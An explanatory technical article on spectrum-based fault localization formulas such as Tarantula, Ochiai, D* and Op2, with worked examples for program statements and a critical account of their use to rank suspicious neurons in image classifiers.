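# Ranking Suspicious Neurons with Spectrum-Based Fault Localization Formulas

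## How does spectrum-based fault localization rank the statements of a program?

Spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) is a debugging technique that ranks the parts of a program by how closely their execution correlates with test failure. A programmer who knows that a program gives wrong results, but not where the mistake is, can start by reading the highest-ranked parts. The technique needs only the outcome of each test and a record of the statements it executed, both of which standard testing tools already produce. Since 2019, researchers have applied SBFL formulas developed for ordinary software to neural networks, with neurons in place of statements.

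### Tests, faults and the hit spectrum

A test runs the program on a chosen input and passes if the output is correct and fails otherwise. In *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009) distinguish three things that programmers loosely call bugs. A fault is the mistake in the code, an error is a wrong internal state that may follow from it, and a failure is a wrong result. A faulty statement can run without causing a failure. In their example, a routine for sorting fractions swaps the numerators but not the denominators, and on some inputs a later swap undoes the error, so the list still comes out in the right order.

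For every statement and every test, SBFL keeps a flag: 1 if the test executed the statement at least once, 0 if it did not. A loop body that runs a thousand times in one test still gets a single 1. Together with the test outcomes, the flags reduce to four counts, which form the statement's hit spectrum:

- a_f, the number of failing tests that executed the statement
- a_p, the number of passing tests that executed it
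- n_f, the number of failing tests that did not execute it
- n_p, the number of passing tests that did not execute it

The letter a stands for "active" and n for "not active". The total number of failing tests, F = a_f + n_f, and the total number of passing tests, P = a_p + n_p, are the same for all statements. A formula combines the four counts into a suspiciousness score, and sorting the statements by this score gives the ranking.

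### Tarantula and a worked example

Tarantula was the first of these formulas in use for debugging. In 2002 Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, presented it as a way of colouring source code according to each statement's part in passing and failing tests. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, then turned the colour into a score:

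Tarantula = (a_f / F) / (a_f / F + a_p / P)

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Dividing by F and P converts the counts to proportions, so a few failing tests can affect the score even when thousands of tests pass.

One example is a short program that should compute the distance between two whole numbers a and b, with an upper limit of 10. The result is the final value of d.

```
s1   d = a - b
s2   if d < 0:
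s3       d = a + b      (fault: should be b - a)
s4   if d > 10:
s5       d = 10
```

Five tests, each a pair of values for a and b, give the following record. A dot means that the test executed the statement.

| Statement | 7, 3 | 20, 5 | 0, 6 | 2, 5 | 4, 9 | a_f | a_p | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | • | • | • | • | • | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| s2 | • | • | • | • | • | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
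| s3 | | | • | • | • | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| s4 | • | • | • | • | • | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| s5 | | • | | | • | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Outcome | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | | | |

Both failing tests executed s3, so a_f / F is 2/2. One of the three passing tests also executed it, so a_p / P is 1/3, and the score is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The same calculation for s5 gives (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60. The statements that every test executed get 0.50, so s3, the faulty statement, ranks first.

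The test with a = 0 and b = 6 passes by luck, since 0 + 6 and 6 − 0 are equal. A stricter method would drop every statement executed by any passing test, including all five in this example. Jones and Harrold compared Tarantula with such a method on a standard set of small C programs. In about 93% of the strict method's runs, the programmer would still have to read at least nine tenths of the program. Jones and Harrold attribute much of Tarantula's advantage to its tolerance of occasional lucky passes.

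### The other formulas

Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao, in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis* (2011), trace two of the common formulas to older work: Jaccard to a botanical paper of 1901 and Ochiai to a paper of 1957. Jaccard measures the overlap between the set of failing tests and the set of tests that executed the statement, dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union. Pinpoint, a tool for diagnosing large online transaction systems, used Jaccard in 2002. Ochiai treats the statement's flags and the test outcomes as two vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them. Abreu and his co-authors brought Ochiai to debugging in 2006, when they found that it located faults better than eight other coefficients, including Tarantula's and Jaccard's.

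*Software Fault Localization Using DStar* (Wong, Debroy and colleagues, 2012) introduced D*, also written DStar. The asterisk stands for an exponent on a_f that the user chooses, and a larger exponent gives more weight to the failing tests that executed the statement. Studies of programs often set it to 2, while the first study of neurons set it to 3. The denominator, a_p + n_f, counts the passing tests that executed the statement and the failing tests that did not. It is zero when every failing test and no passing test executed the statement, so an implementation has to add a small constant or substitute a large score.

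Naish and colleagues derived Op2 theoretically, by looking for the ranking method that would do best on a model program with four statements and one bug over all possible sets of test runs. In Op2, the term for passing tests is always smaller than 1, so it only affects the order of statements with the same a_f.

The full Barinel method, described in *Spectrum-based Multiple Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2009), uses Bayesian probability to find combinations of faults that together explain all the failures. Comparisons of formulas use a one-line version, which equals the share of failures among the tests that executed the statement.

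The table gives all six formulas and their scores for the example program.

| Name | Formula | s3 (faulty) | s5 | s1, s2, s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | (a_f / F) / (a_f / F + a_p / P) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ochiai | a_f / √(F · (a_f + a_p)) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| D* with exponent 2 | a_f² / (a_p + n_f) | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Jaccard | a_f / (a_f + n_f + a_p) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
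| Op2 | a_f − a_p / (P + 1) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Barinel | 1 − a_p / (a_p + a_f) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The formulas use different scales, so only the order within a row matters. All six rank s3 first. Tarantula and Barinel rank s5 second, while the other four give second place to the three statements that always run.

### Accuracy on real programs

In an early test, Jones and Harrold ran Tarantula on 122 faulty versions of the Siemens programs, seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. In 55.7% of the versions, a programmer who followed the ranking would reach the fault after reading less than a tenth of the executable code. On Space, a program with 6,218 executable lines, the figure was 87%. But each Siemens version contained only one fault, which people had inserted deliberately.

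In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) tested whether such results also hold for real programming mistakes. They used 310 real faults from Defects4J, a database of bugs in open-source Java programs that includes the developers' tests and fixes. They also created 2,995 artificial faults by mutation, in which a tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They mutated only statements that the fix for a real fault had touched, so both kinds of fault were in the same places. Their main measure was the EXAM score, the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements, where lower is better.

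They then checked ten claims from earlier papers that one technique beats another. Seven held up on artificial faults, though the differences were small. None held up on real faults, where four reversed and six lost statistical significance. Of the five SBFL formulas, Op2 had the best mean EXAM score on artificial faults (0.0503) and the worst on real ones (0.0476). D* (0.0404) and Ochiai (0.0405) did best on real faults, with Tarantula close behind (0.0429). The paper calls all the differences between formulas negligible. The choice of formula explained at most 2% of the variation in scores that was not due to the fault itself.

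Metallaxis, a technique outside the SBFL family, mutates each statement and observes whether the test results change. Its rank changed more sharply, from best of all the techniques on artificial faults to below every SBFL formula on real ones. It did well on artificial faults partly because a second mutation can exactly undo many of them, which is true of almost no real faults. Experimenters who plant faults can therefore favour one technique unintentionally.

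The rankings help, but they seldom pinpoint the fault. Across all 395 real faults in the database, D* placed at least one faulty statement in the top five in 30% of cases, in the top ten in 39% and in the top 200 in 82%. Most real repairs change several statements, and D* placed all of them in the top ten in 23% of cases. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners said that a tool is useful to them only if the fault appears in the top ten.

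No formula can separate the statements in a stretch of code without branches, because they always run together and so have the same four counts and the same score. Researchers rank tied statements differently. Jones and Harrold give each one the worst rank in the group, which would put s1, s2 and s4 of the example all in fifth place. Pearson and colleagues use the average rank, which would be fourth.

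In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026) simulated 2,880 programs, each with one planted fault, to examine ties. Ochiai ranked the fault first in 29.2% of the programs, D* in 27.1%, Tarantula in 18.4%, and a random order in 1.4%. The size of the fault's tie group was the strongest predictor of whether the fault could be found, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The programs are synthetic, so the percentages are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well they work on real code.

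The margin over chance can also be much smaller. Prenner and Robbes (2025), in *Simple Fault Localization using Execution Traces*, studied short Python programs from programming contests, in which the tests executed 13.5 lines on average. Ochiai ranked a faulty line first in 23.4% of cases and in the top five in 66.7%, compared with 16.9% and 62.3% for a random order. On 27 bugs from QuixBugs, a collection of even shorter programs, Ochiai ranked a faulty line first in 29.6% of cases, compared with 7.4% for a random order, but it did no better than chance within the top three or the top five. A success rate of 60% may therefore be far better than chance or no better at all, depending on how many elements are ranked and how many of them count as correct answers.

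### What the method assumes about execution

All these formulas rely on the fact that a statement cannot affect a run that skips it. If a program fails because it skipped a statement it needed, the fault lies in the condition that caused the skip, and the run did execute that condition. Failed runs that skip a statement, counted by n_f, are therefore evidence that the statement is not faulty. A passed run that executes the statement is much weaker evidence, because faulty code often runs without causing a failure. Abreu and his co-authors attribute Ochiai's good results to its greater sensitivity to activity in failed runs than in passed ones.

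In 30% of the real faults that Pearson and colleagues discuss, the repair only adds statements, so the faulty program contains no wrong statement for a test to execute. For these faults, they marked by hand every place where the missing code could go and accepted any of them as a correct answer.

The method also works best when failing runs, preferably all of them, execute the faulty statement. Naish and colleagues' key condition for some of their theoretical results is that every failing test executes the same bug. A program with a single faulty statement meets this condition automatically, but a program with several faults may not, and then the ranking can mislead. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund's paper on Barinel gives a toy program with two faulty functions and a correct one. Four of its five tests fail. Each faulty function runs in two failing tests and one passing test, for an Ochiai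 score of about 0.6. The correct function runs in two failing tests and no passing test, always alongside a faulty function, and scores 0.7. Both faults can be deduced from individual tests rather than from these correlation scores, because one failing test executes only the first faulty function and another executes only the second.

With neurons as the elements, it is an open question whether either assumption holds.

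### From statements to neurons

The same formulas can score elements other than statements. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, divided the workspace of a simulated robot arm into small cubes and scored each cube by how many failed and successful attempts had passed through it. Scores from past attempts separated new failures from new successes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied the formulas to neurons.

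A neural network is a function with many adjustable values. Its computing units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. One or more hidden layers transform the data, and the output layer gives the result. In the simplest design, each neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, the bias. An activation function then converts this sum, z, into the neuron's output.

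ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common activation function. It returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaky ReLU differs only for negative z, which it multiplies by a small number such as 0.01. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, and inputs 1 and 3 has z = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. Its output is 0 with ReLU and −0.02 with leaky ReLU.

Training sets a network's weights and biases. It starts from arbitrary values and uses a cost function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. The gradient of the cost is the list of its rates of change with respect to each weight and bias. Training repeatedly shifts every value a little in the direction that lowers the cost. Researchers also compute the gradient of a single neuron's output with respect to the input to find how to alter an image so that the neuron responds more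 strongly.

A classifier usually has one output neuron for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest output. A misclassification is an answer that differs from the correct label, and it counts as a failing test. F is therefore the number of test inputs that the network misclassifies, and P is the number that it classifies correctly.

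## How is a neuron given a suspiciousness score?

DeepFault, a 2019 method by Eniser and colleagues, takes a trained network and a set of labelled test inputs and returns a list of k suspicious neurons.

The experiments used six image classifiers for two standard datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and cars. Each dataset has 10,000 test images. The smallest classifier has eight hidden layers of 20 neurons and classifies 95% of the MNIST test images correctly, which gives about 500 failing tests and 9,500 passing ones.

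### The procedure

DeepFault analyses one class of images at a time, for example all the images of the digit 4. For that class, the procedure is:

```
for each hidden neuron n:
    a_f = a_p = n_f = n_p = 0
    for each test image t of the class:
        if output of n on t > threshold:
            correct answer: add 1 to a_p    wrong answer: add 1 to a_f
        otherwise:
            correct answer: add 1 to n_p    wrong answer: add 1 to n_f
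    score of n = formula(a_f, a_p, n_f, n_p)
sort the neurons by score, highest first
    (equal scores: deeper layer first)
return the first k neurons
```

Comparing the neuron's output with the threshold gives a yes or no, which replaces whether the test executed the statement. Each image adds 1 to exactly one of the four counts, so the counts sum to the number of images. The formula is Tarantula, Ochiai or D*, in the same form used in debugging.

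The calculation takes little computing time because a single run of the network on an image gives the outputs of all its neurons. Rashedi and Schupp (2025), in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, timed the original DeepFault code on 1,280 images. It took 3.7 seconds for a network with eight layers of 20 neurons and 27.1 seconds for one with ten layers of 100. Their version took about a quarter of a second for either network. It updates the counts of a whole layer in one vector operation, but it also scores only one chosen layer, so the timings are not fully comparable.

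### From outputs to counts

The following example uses invented numbers for one hidden neuron and ten images of the digit 4. The neuron uses leaky ReLU, as in DeepFault's experiments, so its output can be slightly negative. The threshold is 0.

| Image | Neuron's output | Active? | Network's answer | Test | Count that increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | yes | 4 | pass | a_p |
| 2 | −0.01 | no | 4 | pass | n_p |
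| 3 | 0.60 | yes | 9 | fail | a_f |
| 4 | −0.02 | no | 4 | pass | n_p |
| 5 | 2.30 | yes | 9 | fail | a_f |
| 6 | 0.40 | yes | 4 | pass | a_p |
| 7 | −0.03 | no | 4 | pass | n_p |
| 8 | −0.01 | no | 1 | fail | n_f |
| 9 | 0.90 | yes | 9 | fail | a_f |
| 10 | −0.02 | no | 4 | pass | n_p |

The hit spectrum is a_f = 3, a_p = 2, n_f = 1 and n_p = 4, with F = 4 and P = 6. The three formulas give:

- Tarantula = (3/4) / (3/4 + 2/6) = 0.69
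- Ochiai = 3 / √(4 · 5) = 0.67
- D* with exponent 3 = 3³ / (2 + 1) = 9

The size of an output has no effect once it is above the threshold. Image 5, with an output of 2.30, adds as much to a_f as image 3, with 0.60. The counts are also the same whether the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9 or as a 1.

### The activation threshold

Eniser and colleagues call the threshold "predefined" but don't give its value, so a reader cannot recompute the published scores from the paper alone. Two later adaptations both use 0. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, chose 0 because their networks use ReLU. Rashedi and Schupp found that 0 spread the scores reasonably well over the neurons in the layers they studied. They expect a higher threshold to be useful where most neurons in a layer are active for most inputs.

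A threshold of 0 has the advantage of treating ReLU and leaky ReLU alike, since a neuron of either kind has a positive output exactly when its weighted sum z is positive. The comparison must be strict because a ReLU output is never below 0. A test for "0 or more" would count every ReLU neuron as active on every image and give them all the same hit spectrum.

Other thresholds can change the scores considerably. For the neuron in the example:

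| Threshold | a_f | a_p | n_f | n_p | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The scores of all the other neurons change too, so the ranking may change. Programs have no such setting.

### The design choices

DeepFault scores only hidden neurons. Eniser and colleagues regard the input neurons as correct by construction, since they just hold the image's pixels, and count them as always active. They leave out the output neurons because these only add up weighted values from the last hidden layer and so, in their view, have limited influence on the network's behaviour. This second argument is weaker, because hidden neurons also add up weighted values from the layer before, and training sets the output layer's weights just as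 it sets the others.

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) made the opposite choice in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their repair tool, Arachne, considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. They reasoned that a change closer to the input would probably affect more of the network's behaviour, including answers that were already correct.

The method analyses each class separately because images of the same class produce similar patterns of activity. A classifier for ten digits therefore has ten rankings, one for each digit. Separating the classes also prevents misleading scores when some classes are harder than others. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of each digit, and the network misclassifies 10% of the 9s but only 1% of the other digits. A neuron that is active for every 9 and for nothing else would get a Tarantula score of 0.85 over the whole test set, merely because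 9s are difficult. Among the 9s alone, it is active in every test, failing or passing, so its score is a neutral 0.50.

Ranking neurons separately for each digit leaves fewer failures per ranking. The smallest MNIST network misclassifies about 500 images in all, or only about 50 for each digit.

When two neurons have the same score, DeepFault ranks the one in the deeper layer, closer to the output, first. The stated reason is that deeper layers learn more meaningful representations of the input. This is a general expectation about networks, and nothing in the test results favours the deeper neuron. The rule does not break ties within a layer.

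The number of tests affects how often neurons tie. With four failing and six passing tests, as in the example, only 5 × 7 = 35 hit spectra are possible, so many of a network's 160 neurons would have to share a spectrum with another neuron. With 50 failing and 950 passing tests, 48,501 spectra are possible, and ties should be much rarer, except among neurons that are active for every image or for none. For a neuron that is never active, Tarantula and Ochiai both divide zero by zero, so an implementation has to assign it a score, most naturally 0.

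DeepFault returns a set of neurons because many neurons contribute to a network's output. Eniser and colleagues see little value in identifying a single defective neuron, whereas a programmer looking for a bug may well need to find just one statement. The scores have no natural cutoff, so the user has to choose k, the number of neurons to return. Eniser and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 10 for the MNIST networks and from 10 to 50 for the CIFAR-10 networks. In the smallest MNIST network, the top 10 are about 6% of the hidden neurons.

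For D*, the paper sets the exponent to 3 because it is among the values explored most in earlier studies of programs. It gives no reason specific to neurons, but the choice can change the ranking. For example, with four failing and six passing tests, suppose neuron A is active in three failing and four passing tests, and neuron B in two failing tests and no passing ones. B ranks higher with exponent 2 (4/2 = 2.0 against 9/5 = 1.8), but A ranks higher with exponent 3 (27/5 = 5.4 against 8/2 = 4.0).

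### What a high score means

Eniser and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of insufficient training. They say the top-k neurons probably contribute more than others to wrong answers and need their weights calibrated further. However, the calculation does not use the weights. It measures the correlation between a neuron's activity and the network's mistakes, and badly set weights are only one possible cause of that correlation.

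Suppose the neuron in the example responds to closed loops in the upper half of an image. Some people write a 4 with a closed top, and the network might mistake exactly these 4s for 9s. The neuron would then be active in most of the failing tests and get a high score, although it detects loops correctly. The fault would lie in the later layers, which give the loop too much weight. A neuron can also be active at the wrong time because earlier layers pass it misleading values. Hashemifar and colleagues object to scoring neurons one at a time because a problem in one neuron can affect a whole pathway through the network.

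It is also unclear whether a misclassification implies a fault. Sohn and colleagues point out that people put faults into code, while a network's mistakes emerge from training and its developers expect some of them. A classifier with 95% accuracy may be as good as its design and training data allow. DeepFault would still return k neurons for it, because some neurons always score higher than others, so the list alone is not evidence that those neurons are faulty. The DeepFault paper's evidence comes from a separate experiment that altered correctly classified images to increase the outputs of the top-k neurons, then measured how often the network misclassified the results.

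Even if the interpretation is right, a developer cannot tell from the list what to change. In the smallest MNIST network, a neuron in one of the middle layers has 20 incoming and 20 outgoing weights, and a neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel. DeepFault does not identify which weight is wrong or what value it should have. Eniser and colleagues leave repair to future work, and Hashemifar and colleagues list the arbitrary threshold and the extra step from neurons to weights among the method's drawbacks.

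Arachne shows what this extra step involves. It starts from inputs that the network gets wrong and computes two numbers for each weight into the output layer:

- The gradient is that of the cost function with respect to the weight, computed on these inputs.
- The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from. A weight of 0.5 from a neuron with output 2, for example, contributes 1 to the sum in the output neuron.

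Arachne first keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest gradients. From these it selects every weight that no other kept weight beats on both gradient and effect on the output. It then looks for new values with particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidate solutions move towards the best values that they and the group have found so far. A candidate scores well if it corrects the wrong answers while preserving a sample of correct ones. The selection uses gradients and outputs directly, so it needs no activation threshold or hit spectrum.

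### Later versions of the method

Later researchers keep DeepFault's four counts but change which neurons and which tests contribute to them. Hashemifar and colleagues score only neurons that were important for the network's answer. They rank neurons separately within each layer and link the top k from every layer into a suspicious pathway. They also replace the D* formula with Barinel.

Other variants change which mistakes are counted. According to Rashedi and Schupp, Duran and co-authors (2021) refined the class-by-class analysis to pairs of classes, so that neurons can be ranked separately for 4s mistaken for 9s and 4s mistaken for 1s. Rashedi and Schupp want to find neurons that push the network towards a chosen target class, and they compute the hit spectrum from images of that class only. As they describe the algorithm, though, a failing test is an image of the target class that the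 network assigns to some other class. The counts would then cover images of the target class that the network gets wrong, and it is not obvious that the same neurons cause other images to be mistaken for the target class.

*QNNRepair* (2023) uses the approach to repair quantized networks, which store their weights at reduced numerical precision. It ranks neurons with seven formulas: Tarantula, Ochiai, D*, Jaccard, Ample, Euclid and Wong3.

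## Why do different formulas pick different neurons?

Tarantula, Ochiai and the other common formulas all give a neuron a higher score for being active in more failing tests and a lower score for being active in more passing tests. They can therefore rank two neurons differently only if one neuron is active in more failing tests and more passing tests than the other. The formulas differ in how many extra passing tests cancel out one extra failing test.

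### Three neurons and seven formulas

Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 test images, so F = 10 and P = 90. Three of its hidden neurons have the following (invented) records:

| Neuron | a_f | a_p | Reach: a_f / F | Purity: a_f / (a_f + a_p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| B | 10 | 81 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A neuron's reach is the share of failing tests in which it is active. Its purity is the share of failures among all tests in which it is active. Neuron A is active in most of the failing tests and a fifth of the passing ones. Neuron B is active in nearly every test, passing or failing. Neuron C is active in only two tests, both failing.

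The next table gives the scores under seven formulas. Kulczynski2, the only one not yet introduced, is the plain average of reach and purity. *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these seven on neural network controllers, which repeatedly read the state of a physical system, such as a car, and output the next control action.

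| Formula | A | B | C | Order | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.00 | C, A, B | 20 |
| Jaccard | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 | A, C, B | 21 |
| Ochiai | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | A, C, B | 23 |
| D* with exponent 2 | 3.20 | 1.23 | 0.50 | A, B, C | 24 |
| D* with exponent 3 | 25.6 | 12.3 | 1.0 | A, B, C | 27 |
| Kulczynski2 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.600 | C, B, A | 34 |
| Op2 | 7.80 | 9.11 | 2.00 | B, A, C | 90 |

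The break-even column compares A, which is active in eight failing tests and 18 passing tests, with a fourth neuron that is active in nine failing tests. It gives the largest number of passing tests in which the fourth neuron could be active and still rank above A. This limit is 20 under Tarantula and all 90 under Op2.

Three neurons can stand in six different orders, and the seven formulas produce five of them. Each neuron comes first under at least one formula. Reach and purity explain most of the differences:

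- Tarantula ranks by purity alone. C gets the maximum score of 1.0 although it is inactive in eight of the ten failing tests. A neuron active in all ten failing tests and no passing ones would get the same score.
- Ochiai is the geometric mean of reach and purity, √(reach × purity), so a neuron needs a reasonable value of both. Jaccard gives the same order as their harmonic mean, which is even closer to the smaller of the two values.
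- Kulczynski2 is the arithmetic mean, so a very high value of one can make up for a very low value of the other. C and B both benefit, and A comes last by a tiny margin.
- Op2 ranks by reach and uses purity only to separate neurons with equal reach.

The ranking from D* depends on its exponent. With exponent 1 the order is A, C, B, as for Jaccard. With exponents from 2 to 6 it is A, B, C, and with exponents of 7 or more it is B, A, C, as for Op2. For any set of tests, a large enough exponent gives the same order as Op2 among neurons with a_f above zero, because the smallest difference in a_f then outweighs any difference in the denominator.

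### Formulas that always give the same ranking

Some formulas look different but always put the neurons in the same order. They are then rank-equivalent, and trying both adds no information. Tarantula and Barinel are an example. Dividing the top and bottom of each formula by its numerator gives:

```
Tarantula = 1 / (1 + (F / P) · (a_p / a_f))
Barinel   = 1 / (1 + a_p / a_f)
```

F and P are the same for every neuron, so the Tarantula and Barinel scores depend only on the ratio a_p / a_f, and both fall as it rises. Naish and colleagues proved the closely related result that Tarantula is rank-equivalent to CBI Increase, which subtracts the overall failure rate from purity. Barinel equals purity, and the failure rate is the same for every neuron, so Barinel also produces the same ranking.

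Neurons that are never active are an exception, because Tarantula and Barinel are both undefined for them. If an implementation adds a small constant to each denominator, such a neuron gets the lowest possible score under Tarantula (0) and the highest under Barinel (1).

Jaccard and D* with exponent 1 are also rank-equivalent. If x is the D* score, a_f / (a_p + n_f), then Jaccard equals x / (1 + x), which increases with x.

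Euclid, one of the seven formulas in *QNNRepair*, is the square root of a_f + n_p. Since n_p = P − a_p, it ranks neurons by a_f − a_p, as do at least seven other formulas in Naish and colleagues' list. This difference is −10 for A, −71 for B and 2 for C. A neuron that is never active has a difference of 0, so it would rank above A and B. These formulas work poorly for networks because passing tests usually far outnumber failing ones.

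An experiment by Hashemifar and colleagues confirms that Tarantula and Barinel are equivalent in practice. They reran DeepFault on six networks with Tarantula, Ochiai and Barinel, using three values of k per network, and measured each network's loss and accuracy on images altered to excite the top-k neurons. All 36 figures for Barinel are identical to those for Tarantula, while the figures for Ochiai differ. Hashemifar and colleagues take the similar results of different formulas as support for their approach, but the agreement between Tarantula and Barinel adds no support because the two formulas must return the same list.

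The pattern changes in Hashemifar and colleagues' own method, which scores only neurons that were critical for the network's answer. Barinel's accuracy figures match Ochiai's in 31 of 36 cases and Tarantula's in none. The method counts a passing image towards a neuron's passing tests only if the neuron was critical for that image, so P varies from neuron to neuron and Barinel no longer has to be equivalent to Tarantula. But nothing in the formulas would make Barinel agree with Ochiai, and the paper doesn't explain why it does, so the Barinel results for this method are hard to interpret.

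### What "optimal" means

Naish and colleagues derived Op2 from a model program that executes either S1 or S2, and then either S3 or S4. S4 contains the bug, but sometimes gives the right result. S1 and S2 are correct, but one of them may happen to run mostly in failing tests and so look suspicious.

Naish and colleagues consider every possible collection of a given number of test runs that includes at least one failure. For each collection, a formula scores 1 point if it ranks S4 alone in first place, a fraction if S4 ties for first (1/2 for two statements, 1/3 for three), and 0 otherwise. A formula is optimal if no other formula has a higher total. Every collection has equal weight, so a formula that is optimal in this sense may not be best for the tests programmers actually write.

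The proof assumes a single bug, so the buggy statement has an n_f of 0. Any statement with n_f above zero is therefore correct and belongs at the bottom of the ranking. The remaining statements all have a_f = F, and only a_p can separate them. Naish and colleagues count the possible collections and show that ranking these statements by a_p, lowest first, gives the highest total. Op2 follows both rules, as does any other optimal formula they describe. The argument extends to many other programs with a single bug.

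With 100 tests, Op2 scores 96.8% of the possible points, Kulczynski2 94.0%, Ochiai 91.3%, Jaccard 88.6% and Tarantula 82.2%. Most of Op2's score comes from the first rule. A formula that only moves statements with n_f above zero to the bottom and leaves the rest tied scores 93.8%, more than Ochiai.

Xie and co-authors (2013) used a stricter standard, under which one formula is better than another only if it never ranks the faulty statement lower, whatever the program and the tests. Among 30 formulas, they found two groups that no other formula in the comparison beats for programs with a single fault. One group contains Op2, and the other contains formulas that use only a_f.

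Reach and purity show why Tarantula does worse under the single-fault assumption. The faulty statement has a reach of 1 and some purity p. Consider a correct statement with reach r and purity q:

- Under Tarantula, it outranks the fault if q is greater than p.
- Under Ochiai, it outranks the fault only if r × q is greater than p. This is a harder condition to meet, because r is at most 1.
- Under Op2, it outranks the fault only if r equals 1 and q is greater than p.

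Ochiai therefore makes every mistake of this kind that Op2 makes, and Tarantula makes every one that Ochiai makes.

### Why the theory does not fit neurons

Op2 is optimal only if a faulty element is active in every failing test. There is little reason to expect this of neurons, since many of them contribute to each answer. If several badly trained neurons each contribute to some of the mistakes, they can all have n_f above zero. Op2 then ranks them below every neuron that is active in all failing tests.

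Many of the neurons that Op2 ranks first may simply be active most of the time. If a neuron is active for 90% of images, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, it has a 35% chance of being active in all of 10 failing tests. More failing tests lower this chance, but a neuron that is active for 99% of images still has a 60% chance of being active in all of 50, which is about as many failing tests as the smallest MNIST network has for each digit.

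Tarantula has the opposite weakness. It gives a perfect score to any neuron that is active in at least one failing test and no passing tests (a_p = 0). This suits a fault that causes a failure whenever the faulty element is active, but a neuron that is active for only one image also gets a perfect score if the network gets that image wrong. In the example, a tenth of the tests fail, so a neuron that responds to one random image has a 10% chance of a perfect score. If a network has many rarely active neurons, they can therefore fill Tarantula's top places by chance.

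Even for programs, the best formula for one bug may not be the best for several. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao show in *Spectral debugging* how to adapt formulas that do well with several bugs so that they are also optimal with one. By the two rules above, adding a large constant to the score of every statement with n_f = 0 would be enough. For neurons, this change would again favor those that are almost always active, as Op2 does.

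The single-fault case may also help explain why the choice of formula made so little difference for real bugs in Java programs. When the leading candidates all have n_f = 0, all seven formulas rank them by a_p and give the same order. The rankings can differ much more when neurons are inactive in some of the failing tests.

### Which formula does best on networks

No formula has performed best in every experiment. Eniser and colleagues compared Tarantula, Ochiai and D* with exponent 3. They altered images to excite each formula's top-k neurons and considered a formula more successful if the network misclassified more of those images. This measures how strongly the chosen neurons can disturb the network, but doesn't show that their weights are wrong.

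Ochiai did best on two of the three MNIST networks, although not for every k. In the smallest network, with k = 1, accuracy on the altered images fell to 10% with Ochiai, 13% with D* and 16% with Tarantula. Each figure comes from only 100 images, so the gap between Ochiai and Tarantula is six images.

Tarantula did best overall on the three CIFAR-10 networks. It beat Ochiai on two of them and was about level with it on the third. The largest CIFAR-10 network still classified 88% of the altered images correctly with Ochiai and k = 10, but just over 60% with Tarantula. D* did much worse than both on CIFAR-10, and no better than a random choice of neurons. Eniser and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to name a best formula.

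The formulas also chose neurons in different layers. In the largest CIFAR-10 network, most of D*'s top neurons were in the early hidden layers, while Tarantula's tended to be in later ones. This may be because neurons in early layers respond to simple features found in most images, which would give them records like B's. D* with exponent 3 ranks B above C, and Tarantula does the reverse. DeepFault's tie-breaking rule could add to the difference, because all neurons with a_p = 0 and at least one failing test share Tarantula's top score, and the rule puts the deepest first.

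Hashemifar and colleagues' rerun of DeepFault only partly agrees with the original results. Tarantula reduced accuracy more than Ochiai did in 14 of 18 comparisons, including eight of the nine on CIFAR-10. But Tarantula also did better for all three values of k on the MNIST network with five layers of 30 neurons, which was one of the two networks where Ochiai had led in the original experiment. The new networks had the same layer sizes but different weights, and possibly a different activation function, so Ochiai's lead may not hold across networks of that design.

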